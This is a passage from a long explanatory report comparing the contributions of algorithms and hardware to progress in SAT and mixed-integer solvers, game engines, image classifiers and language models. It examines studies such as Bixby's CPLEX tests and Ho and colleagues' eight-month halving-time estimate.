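| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the three old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Average of the three new solvers | 94 | 191 |
| Solved by at least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Solved by at least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

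The new solvers finished an average of 94 problems each on the old computer, while the old solvers averaged 80 on the new computer. Both groups finished 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group finished. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

Old solvers on old computers solved an average of 53 problems. New hardware alone adds 27 and new software alone adds 41, but the two together add 138, so about half of the improvement required both. By Shapley value, software accounts for 55% of the total gain and hardware for 45%. For problems solved by at least one solver, new hardware alone adds 37, new software alone adds 37, and combining them adds another 37.

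Some solvers also benefited much more than others from the new computer. Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve three more problems, while siege went from solving 37 to solving 93. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race and solved the most problems on the new computer, but on the old one it was the worst of the three new solvers, and a test on that machine alone would have favored Glucose. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, though they suspect that MapleSat19's data structures and its tuning for modern hardware contributed.

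A side experiment separates ideas from programming skill by using SAT solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware. One uses the backtracking search that dominated until the late 1990s. Another uses the method that replaced it, in which the solver learns a new constraint from each dead end. Whether the newer method or the newer computer came out ahead depended on whether the solvers first ran a program that simplifies the formula. Without that program, the newer method on the old computer solved 31 problems and the older method on the new computer solved 4. When both solvers ran it first, the older method on the new computer solved 45, while the newer method on the old computer still solved 31.

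The test probably underestimates hardware's contribution. Fichte and colleagues used only solvers that run on a single core, and they limited memory to what a computer from about 2002 would have had, although doubling the limit made little difference for the solvers they checked. But they also chose problems that old solvers had some chance of solving, which underestimates software's contribution for the same reason as in the mixed-integer tests. The number of problems solved doesn't convert to a speedup at a fixed rate, so these results can't be compared directly with the 50-fold figure.

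### Where the factor of 43 million comes from

The most famous figure in this field is much larger and comes from Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin. He described a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and linear-programming software of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. He credited a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* objects that this conclusion relied on linear solvers, which are "just a single example".

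The evidence is even narrower, since the numbers match a test of a single planning model in Bixby (2017), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. The model had about 400,000 constraints and 1.6 million variables. In November 2002, Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi, started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it finished after 29.8 days. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for the slower processors of 1988 gives 82 years.

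The software factor comes from a single model, and the 82-year figure was evidently calculated rather than measured. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thinks it very likely that someone chose the example because its speed-up was large. Even if we accept the figures, "vastly exceeded" is a comparison of the raw factors, and on a log scale algorithms account for 61% of the total speed-up.

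The gap between algorithms and machines is smaller in a broader test of linear programs. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports an average improvement between 1988 and 2004 of 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from machines. On a log scale, algorithms account for 52% of the combined improvement and machines for 48%. The famous model gained about 13 times as much from algorithms as the average model did.

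Bixby ran every version of CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on almost 1,900 mixed-integer programs from industry and academia, using identical computers and a time limit of 30,000 seconds. He compared each version with the next on the models that at least one of the two could solve, then multiplied the average speed-ups together to get a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times.

Koch and colleagues also cite Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the same first and last versions, which found an average speed-up of only 67.9, less than 1/400 of that figure. Time limits are probably the main reason for the difference. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the models within 30,000 seconds, and if each failure counts as 30,000 seconds, a direct comparison leaves out the extra time the old version would have needed. Multiplying the speed-ups step by step avoids much of this problem, but each step averages over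 a different set of models, so possibly no single model became 29,000 times faster to solve.

The method used to measure software progress can change whether software or hardware appears to have improved more. Bixby estimates that current software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a current machine. This calculation uses the step-by-step figure of 29,000, extended to 2017 with a further 43-fold gain from Gurobi. Replacing the 29,000 with Lodi's 67.9 and leaving the rest unchanged makes the old software on the new machine faster by a factor of about 1.5. Lodi's figure is surely too low as a measure of software progress, but the 300-fold estimate is much less reliable than it looks.

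Bixby's history also shows that these gains can come decades after the ideas behind them were published. The largest single jump, more than tenfold, came with CPLEX 6.5 in 1998. Its developers had gone through some thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had hardly used, and built in as much of it as they could.

### A wider sample, and chess

Grace collected evidence from SAT, chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (which includes mixed-integer programs) and machine learning. She estimated that, overall, gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If gains are counted in doublings, algorithms account for between a third and a half of the total, a smaller share than in the studies of mixed-integer solvers.

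Part of the difference comes from who chose the problems. Grace trusts competitions more than retrospective surveys because organizers pick the problems before anyone knows how much progress there will be. In SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, performance improved by 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. By contrast, a researcher who selected problems to illustrate progress listed one that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, on hardware he did not clearly specify.

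The competitions also show larger gains on harder problems. Industrial and handcrafted problems that had taken less than a second became about 9% quicker to solve each year, while those that had taken more than 100 seconds became 24% quicker. An average speed-up for SAT therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard problems, just as the gain from some neural network designs depends on the scale of training.

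*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022) summarizes the research that cast doubt on the Council's claim. It draws on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to cover many more kinds of algorithm. It measures how the number of steps grows with problem size, which leaves out most of the practical engineering in a commercial solver. About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% had improved at least as much as hardware. Linear solvers are therefore a poor guide to algorithms in general, and people tend to cite the fields where progress was fast.

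Chess engines can play one another, and their results are used to calculate Elo ratings. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the available points in a match. Grace finds that the best programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with perhaps half of that due to hardware. The data are quite noisy. In 2008, for example, a Swedish rating list moved to much faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, so the list alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

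Comparisons on equal hardware avoid this problem. On equivalent machines, Rybka 4.1 rated about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006. Converting that gap into compute depends on how many points a faster computer adds. Chess forums commonly estimate 60 points per doubling of processor speed, which would make the newer engine's advantage equivalent to a machine about ten times faster. Grace's own breakdown of the Swedish hardware change leaves at most 30 points per doubling, which would make it equivalent to a machine at least 100 times faster.

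Both versions ran on modern machines, so we still can't tell from this comparison whether the newer engine is better on any computer or only on a fast one. A 2008 experiment with two Go programs comes closer to an answer. Both programs chose their moves by simulating the rest of the game many times. FatMan, the weaker program, needed 1,024 simulations to play about as well as MoGo did with 64. If a simulation took both programs about the same amount of computation, MoGo had a 16-fold advantage even at a very small scale, so it didn't need a big machine to be the better program. Each further doubling of computation added around 100 points, with diminishing returns.

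### Hardware that needs a different algorithm

At other times, progress has depended on having both a suitable algorithm and a suitable machine. In the 1960s, an early commercial mixed-integer solver ran on a version of the IBM 7094, one of the leading computers of the time, that stored its data on tape. Jumping between branches of the search was impractical on tape, so the solver had to follow each branch to the bottom before it could turn back. Later machines removed this restriction, and developers replaced this very inefficient search with better ones.

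Multicore chips have similarly affected which algorithm is best for linear programs. The two main methods are the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions, and barrier methods, which cut through its interior. Barrier methods split well across many cores, while attempts to split the simplex method had, by Bixby's account in 2012, essentially failed. As a result, barrier methods were increasingly the faster choice on large problems.

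Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips behind most of deep learning, are a more extreme case. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading linear or mixed-integer solver that used them, so a decade of rapid progress in GPUs had not helped these solvers. GPUs are best at dense calculations, where most of the numbers in a table are nonzero, but a typical optimization problem is a huge table made up almost entirely of zeros.

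GPU solvers for large linear programs have since become competitive by using a different algorithm, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method. It repeatedly multiplies the problem's table by a list of numbers, and a GPU can spread this work over thousands of small processors. GPUs were of little use for the older methods, which solve systems of equations through long chains of dependent steps. The new method usually needs many more rounds to reach a very precise answer, so it would often be a poor choice on an ordinary processor.

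### How far the comparison extends to neural networks

The solver experiments closely resemble the training runs that measure a compute-equivalent gain. Both have difficulty with targets that the old method cannot reach and with methods built for modern hardware.

When an old mixed-integer solver fails to solve a problem within two hours, it usually fails within 24 as well, so faster machines add few solved problems. Neural networks have improved much more steadily with compute. Hardware can therefore account for more of the progress in deep learning, and we should be cautious about assuming that algorithms contributed the same share there as in mixed-integer programming.

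Solvers also have a fixed target, since any two correct solvers find the same optimal value for a given problem and differ only in how long they take. Language models have no such target, which is one reason their measured progress depends so much on the choice of metric.

Finally, a solver needs no training data, because its developers write out the method it uses. A neural network learns most of what it can do from examples, so an old design trained on modern text is not really the old system. A full experiment would test old and new versions of the computer, the algorithm and the data, which makes eight combinations instead of four.

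## Image classification: compute, data and algorithms since 2012

Image networks are small enough to retrain, so researchers could run old and new methods side by side, which is part of what others had done for solvers. The main studies date from 2020 to 2022 and cover networks that are now old, so they are best read as history.

The standard test is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of test images for which the network's first guess is right, while top-5 accuracy allows it five guesses. The usual baseline is AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in deep learning. Like most of its successors, it is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image.

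### The 44-fold fall in training compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks need to match AlexNet. They trained open-source versions of popular networks with nearly the same settings and counted the compute each one used to reach AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. That compute is proportional to the operations per image times the number of epochs, or passes through the training images.

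Training EfficientNet-B0 (2019) to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet itself. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet-B0 took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the compute needed to reach this accuracy halved every 16 months. The table shows the networks that held the record for least compute between AlexNet and EfficientNet-B0.

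| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per image | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Some more accurate networks did poorly on this measure. VGG-11 was more accurate than AlexNet once fully trained but needed 1.4 times the compute to reach AlexNet's level. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 that became the field's standard, cut the compute needed by only a factor of 2.2. It was larger than necessary to match AlexNet's accuracy, and shrinking it made it about twice as efficient.

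The result also depends on training details. The suggested settings cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, tenfold at fixed points. Many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, just as the first cut took effect. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, the measured gains often rose by a factor of 2 to 4, though final accuracy hardly changed. They kept the old schedule for AlexNet. AlexNet's accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points in its last 28 epochs. Without those epochs, the overall gain would have been 30-fold.

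OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of this work, compares the 44-fold gain from algorithms with the 11-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought over the same period, and concludes that algorithms yielded more than hardware. On a log scale, algorithms account for 61% of the combined gain. But that comparison leaves out the growth in spending. Hernandez and Brown also combine the 25-fold algorithmic gain up to 2018 with an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. In that calculation, algorithms account for only 20% of the growth in effective compute, also on a log scale. They call it more speculative than the rest of their paper, partly because the largest runs were not image classifiers.

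Hernandez and Brown believe that 44-fold is an underestimate. Developers tune new networks for their final accuracy, and nobody had tuned them to reach AlexNet's level with as little compute as possible. The figure also leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier methods, and those methods might have needed enormous amounts of compute to match it. Hernandez and Brown suggest that such new capabilities could represent a gain of 100-fold or more, but they did not measure this. For a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, they found a 10-fold gain and a halving time of 17 months, almost the same rate as for AlexNet's accuracy.

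### A formula fitted to 124 networks

Erdil and Besiroglu did no retraining. They collected the published ImageNet results of 124 networks, with at most three from any paper, and estimated the compute behind each. They left out reimplementations of older networks, as well as networks designed by automated search, such as EfficientNet. They then fitted this formula for top-1 accuracy P:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

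C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. C is the (log) effective compute budget, and D is the effective data budget. Compute and the number of training images are measured relative to AlexNet's, so for AlexNet every term except α₁ and β₁ is zero. With their fitted values of 0.889 and 1.783, the formula gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to AlexNet's actual accuracy of about 63%.

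Because the two factors multiply, a shortage of data limits the gains from compute. σ(C) approaches 1 as compute grows, but a network using 2012 methods and only AlexNet's training images would still level off at about 86%. When both factors are close to 1, the error rate is roughly the sum of a term that shrinks with compute and a term that shrinks with data. This resembles Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with compute in place of model size and constants that improve over time.

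The halving time follows from two of the coefficients. Each year adds α_year = 0.159 to C. Matching that with compute, whose coefficient is 0.154, would require raising ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154 = 1.03, or using 2.8 times as much compute. This gives a halving time of about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu resampled their data many times and report an average of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few networks, most of them recent, to estimate how the rate changed.

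Progress that enters through α_year is compute-augmenting, meaning it has the same effect as more compute, while progress that enters through β_year is data-augmenting and has the same effect as more images. Data-augmenting progress is different from data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of images. The estimate of β_year, 0.019, is not statistically distinguishable from zero. By Shapley value, compute-augmenting progress explains 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement as data-augmenting progress.

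The Shapley values also divide each gain in accuracy between algorithms, compute and data. BiT-L, ViT-H/14 and ViT-e are large networks that came later and were trained on far more images than ImageNet has. The two ViTs are vision Transformers, which apply the Transformer design to patches of an image.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
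| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI sums this up as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. That is a very rough summary of eleven comparisons, which average 43%, 41% and 17%. The change over time is more informative. Algorithms are credited with most of the early gains, when the number of training images stayed the same, but with only a quarter to a third of those from ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-101 to the large later networks. "Data" here means only the number of images, so any benefit from better images or labels is counted under algorithms.

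Why 9 months and not 16? One explanation Erdil and Besiroglu give is their objection to easy targets. Their formula gives these halving times:

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

These figures don't really support their explanation. The formula gives less than 8 months even for a target slightly below AlexNet's accuracy, so the easy target can't account for 16 months. Most of the variation comes from the last row, where the target is above the 86% ceiling for 2012 methods on AlexNet's data.

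Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that retraining every network with modern software hides the gains from faster GPU libraries. But these libraries reduce training time, not the number of operations, so they could matter only for networks whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from chip time. The disagreement is less serious than it looks, since 16 months is well within their interval.

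### Old networks with new recipes

A date variable in a formula combines the effects of everything that changed over the years. To identify those changes, researchers have retrained old networks with modern methods. Ho and colleagues note that Karpathy cut the error rate of the 1989 digit-reading network by 60% this way. Three studies took a similar approach with ResNets.

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) started with a 200-layer ResNet and added improvements one at a time. Better training methods raised its top-1 accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4%. Lengthening training from 90 to 350 epochs at first lowered accuracy by 0.5 points because the network overfitted, or learned peculiarities of its training images. Longer training helped only after they added regularization, which means methods of preventing overfitting,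 such as altering the images at random or skipping layers. The largest single gain, 1.5 points, came from weakening an older form of regularization that the new ones had made excessive.

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) investigated why vision Transformers had overtaken convolutional networks. They first trained ResNets with a recipe close to the one used for Transformers. Then they changed the architecture step by step to resemble the Swin Transformer, a leading design, but without adding attention, the Transformer's central mechanism. They called the resulting network ConvNeXt. Its smaller version reached 82.0% accuracy, against 81.3% for a Swin Transformer that uses about as many operations per image. Researchers had already studied each of the changes separately over the previous decade.

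Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, left the architecture of ResNet-50 alone and changed only the recipe.

| Study | Starting network | Old recipe | New recipe | New recipe and architecture | Gain from recipe | Gain from architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues | ResNet-200 | 79.0% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 78.8% | 82.0% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
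| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-200 | 78.2% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Wightman and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% | – | 4.3 | – |

The recipe accounts for between 46% and 73% of the gain in the three rows that include both kinds of change. These shares depend on the architectures chosen and the order of the changes, since both studies changed most of the recipe before the architecture. They also depend on how good the new recipe is. Wightman and colleagues got ResNet-50 to 79.8% in 300 epochs, one point higher than Liu and colleagues did in the same number. From that baseline, ConvNeXt's architecture would add 2.2 points instead of 3.2, unless a better recipe also improved ConvNeXt.

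Part of the gain from the recipe comes from compute, because the new recipes run for 300 to 600 epochs instead of 90. Wightman and colleagues' shortest recipe runs for 100 epochs on smaller images, using a little under 60% of the original training compute, and still reaches 78.1%. So 2.0 of the 4.3 points required no extra compute. The other 2.3 points came from longer training together with the methods that make it useful.

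More data also helped, especially in larger networks. Liu and colleagues trained some ConvNeXts on about 14 million images before training them on ImageNet. This raised accuracy by 0.8 points for the smallest version and 2.3 points for a large one. However, the first stage alone processed more than three times as many images as a normal run on ImageNet alone, so the gains were not due to data alone.

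### Untuned baselines

Researchers usually train a new architecture with current methods and compare it with published results for older networks. If nobody has retrained the older networks, the new architecture gets credit for several years of improvements in training. Published accuracies for the unmodified ResNet-50 ranged from 75.2% to 79.5% before Wightman and colleagues reached 80.4%, so a new design could look several points better or no better at all, depending on which figure it was compared with.

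ResNet-50-D, a modified ResNet-50, had a published accuracy of 79.3%, more than 3 points above the standard ResNet-50, but its inventors had also improved the training recipe. When Wightman and colleagues used their own 600-epoch recipe to train both networks, the difference was 0.3 points.

For ResNeXt-50, another successor, their results include all four combinations of old and new.

| | Old recipe | 600-epoch recipe |
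|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 80.5% |

Switching from ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-50 added 1.5 points of accuracy with the old training recipe but only 0.1 with the new one, which is within the typical variation between runs with different random starting points. The architecture therefore accounts for 34% of the total gain if it is counted before the recipe and 2% if it is counted after. In this case the architecture and the recipe were partly substitutes. But Wightman and colleagues had tuned the new recipe for ResNet-50, and with their shorter recipes ResNeXt-50 kept a lead of 0.6 to 1.1 points.

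A comparison can therefore be unfair even when both networks are trained the same way. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision Transformer of about the same size, then trained each network with both recipes. ResNet-50 led by 0.3 points when both networks used its recipe, and DeiT-S led by 1.2 points when both used the other. With each network on its own recipe, DeiT-S led by 0.5 points, compared with 3.7 points in the published figures (79.8% for DeiT-S and 76.1% for ResNet-50).

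The gain since AlexNet could be well below 44-fold if measured in chip time instead of operations. EfficientNet-B0, which set the 44-fold record, uses about a tenth of the operations of ResNet-50 per image, but it processed images only about 1.5 times as fast when Wightman and colleagues timed the trained networks on the same GPU. On Google's AI chips, Bello and colleagues' retrained and rescaled ResNets were 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets of similar accuracy.

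Untuned baselines distort estimates of overall software progress less. Training recipes are part of software, so Erdil and Besiroglu were right to include them in the yearly trend, and they count longer training as compute. However, the trend does not separate out the contribution of new architectures, which the retraining studies suggest was considerably smaller than the published comparisons implied.

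### Estimates since 2022

A search found no new estimate from 2025 or 2026 of the rate of software progress in image classification. Recent papers still use the 2022 figure. *GATE* expresses it as 0.4 powers of ten a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists it as one of four estimates of how quickly AI becomes more efficient.

The nine-month halving time is close to the figure of about eight months for language models, but this agreement is weak evidence for either estimate because the interval for vision is wide enough to fit almost any plausible rate. The two estimates also share an author and a method, which fits a formula with a time trend to published results. If part of that trend comes from methods that help more at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue for language models, both estimates could be wrong in the same way.

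## Language models: statistical estimates from published results, 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues estimated the eight-month halving time for language models by applying to text the method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image networks. Most later work on software progress either builds on this estimate or disputes it.

### The data

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models from 226 papers and ran the tests themselves for 25 models. They used perplexity on three long-standing text benchmarks: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank. The two WikiText benchmarks consist of Wikipedia articles and share the same test passages.

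The fit requires each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. Only 231 models had all four, and 103 of them were Transformers. Most of the rest were LSTMs and other recurrent networks. For the main analysis, Ho and colleagues kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50. They also left out distilled models and models that look up stored text, because these probably scale differently.

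Data are sparse before 2017, and most of the models are small by recent standards. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, while GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23.

Test conditions also varied. In one reimplementation of a small GPT-3, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, without increasing its total size, cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of software progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change had the same effect as nearly four years of progress. They expect such differences to act mostly as noise, because test conditions would have had to improve steadily to produce the whole trend. When they repeated the fit using only models trained on the benchmark's own training text, the halving time was 5.7 months, close to their main result.

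### The formula

The starting point is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Ho and colleagues replace N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with time t, in years, even if the real quantities stay the same:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Substituting these into the scaling law gives the formula they fit:

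L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

Here α_year = α × g_N and β_year = β × g_D. The regression estimates α, β, α_year and β_year, and the growth rates follow by division: g_N = α_year/α and g_D = β_year/β. Because training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. The halving time is therefore:

T = ln 2 / (α_year/α + β_year/β)

In the paper's first version, a March 2024 preprint, Ho and colleagues estimated α = 0.068, α_year = 0.004, β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036. Effective model size then grows at a rate of 0.06 a year and effective data at 0.90. These rates sum to 0.96, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The median across many resamples of the data was 8.4 months.

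The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates because it requires dividing by very small exponents. In the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, β was 0.030 instead of 0.040, while β_year barely changed. This shortened the halving time by about two months.

### Choosing among formulas

This formula is one of 15 that Ho and colleagues compared, each with six strengths of regularization, here a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Some formulas allowed the constants, the exponents or the rates of progress to differ between benchmarks. Others allowed progress only in the use of parameters, only in the use of data, or through changes in the exponents.

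They compared the formulas by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted each formula to all the language models except one, predicted the loss of the omitted model, and repeated this for every model. The table gives the lowest average squared error for some of the formulas in the preprint, along with two kinds of formula that they included only for comparison.

| Formula | Squared error |
|---|---|
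| Chosen formula: A and B differ between benchmarks | 0.0486 |
| Rates of progress also differ between benchmarks | 0.0485 |
| Progress only through changing exponents | 0.063 |
| No software progress | 0.063 |
| Total compute in place of N and D | 0.72 |

They chose a formula that predicted almost as well as the best one, had two fewer parameters and gave a single rate of progress for all three benchmarks. It explained about 91% of the variation in the models left out of the fit. Its squared error of 0.0486 means a typical prediction missed the loss by about 0.22, or roughly two years of software progress.

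The formula based only on total compute failed because it ignored the balance between model size and data. It would predict the same performance for a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens as for a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

Cross-validation selects formulas that predict loss well, but it doesn't test whether they divide the credit correctly between software and scale. Formulas that divide it differently can predict loss almost equally well.

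### The results

In the NeurIPS paper, the chosen formula gives a halving time of 6.1 months. The median across all the formulas compared is 7.5 months, which is the basis for "approximately every 8 months". Halving every 7.5 months over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 compounds to the 22,000-fold gain.

Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and they wouldn't expect one to, because nobody in 2014 trained an old design with enough compute to match a recent model. Uncertainty in the halving time also compounds. Its 90% interval is 1.7 to 22.5 months, which over nine years implies gains from more than 10^19-fold down to about 28-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the shortest halving times.

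Ho and colleagues also ran a simpler check, which gave a slower rate of progress. They looked for models that matched the perplexity of either of two reference models, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, and measured how the compute used fell over time. It halved every 12 months for Megatron-LM and every 17 months for ALiBi. In the preprint, the same check had given 6 to 15 months, depending on the reference model. Few models are similar enough for this kind of comparison, so they rely on the formula instead.

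They then used the fitted formula to calculate Shapley values for the fall in perplexity between pairs of models. These are some of the revised figures:

| Comparison | Larger model | More data | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
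| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

The paper summarizes the full table as 60–95% for compute and data scaling and 5–40% for algorithms. These ranges fit the preprint's table slightly better, because the first row of the later version attributes 44% to algorithms. The values come from point estimates, and Ho and colleagues describe them as illustrative.

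A weakness of this method is visible in the row from the LSTM to the Transformer, where it attributes only 18% of the improvement to software, even though the change of architecture is probably the most important algorithmic advance of the period. In this version of the formula, software improves only with the date, so a 2018 model is credited with two years of average progress whatever its design. Any extra benefit from the Transformer is counted as prediction error or absorbed into the coefficients for size and data.

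Scaling accounts for a larger share of progress in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues think the main reason is that compute grew faster from about 2018. The larger share can't be evidence that algorithmic innovation slowed, because the formula assumes a constant rate of software progress. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the lead researchers, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the result does not necessarily mean such innovation has been slowing.

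They also tested for a one-time change in the rate of software progress. Progress was faster after each cutoff year they tried, from 2016 to 2020, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but say their data might miss a smaller one.

### The Transformer and Chinchilla

To estimate the Transformer's contribution separately, Ho and colleagues added a factor that lowers the reducible loss of every Transformer by the same percentage. The fitted reduction was only 5.4%, but loss falls so slowly with compute that the NeurIPS paper estimates it would take 9.6 times as much compute to match it without a Transformer, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The preprint's figure was 7.2. On a log scale, the NeurIPS estimate is 23% of the 22,000-fold software gain, or nearly two years of progress.

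These numbers apply to a run of 10^25 FLOP. The estimated gain hardly changes with scale (it is still 8.4 at 10^22 FLOP), but the formula allows little growth because it gives Transformers and older networks the same exponents. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gain does grow, from single digits in small runs to several hundred at large scale.

A benchmark with longer contexts might also show a larger gain, because Transformers make better use of long passages than recurrent networks do. Hernandez and Brown found a larger advantage on a translation task, where a Transformer used 61 times less compute to match a 2014 network.

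The other advance they examined is Chinchilla rebalancing. Before 2022, developers followed a scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues that favoured large models trained on relatively little text. GPT-3, for example, used about 1.7 tokens per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that smaller models trained on more text would do better for the same compute, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

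Ho and colleagues calculated the gain directly from the two scaling laws, without using their data on published models. For each compute budget, they calculated the loss under the older recommendation and how much less compute the newer one would need to match it. In the preprint, the gain was 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2 and 4-fold at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. The NeurIPS paper lowers these figures to 1.25 and 1.6. In its summary of the preprint, Epoch AI equates Chinchilla to 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. With the revised gains and a 7.5-month halving time, Chinchilla would equal only two to five months.

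### Why the interval changed

People cite this work with at least three different intervals. The table shows where two of them come from, with all values in months.

| Version | Chosen formula | Formulas combined | In the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 95% interval | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 5 to 14 |
| NeurIPS, 95% interval | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | – |
| NeurIPS, 90% interval | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 2 to 22 |

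Much of the apparent widening comes from the two abstracts reporting different intervals. The preprint's abstract gives the interval for the chosen formula, which leaves out uncertainty about the choice of formula. The NeurIPS abstract gives the interval for the combined formulas, which was already wide in the preprint. It also reports a 90% interval instead of a 95% one, which makes the widening look smaller than it was.

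Ho and colleagues made two other changes that affected the numbers themselves. They rechecked their data and corrected errors, and they changed how they combined the formulas. In the preprint, they pooled the ten best-scoring pairs of formula and regularization strength, so several of the ten could be versions of the same formula. In the NeurIPS paper, they used each formula once, with its best regularization strength, which better represents the disagreement between formulas.

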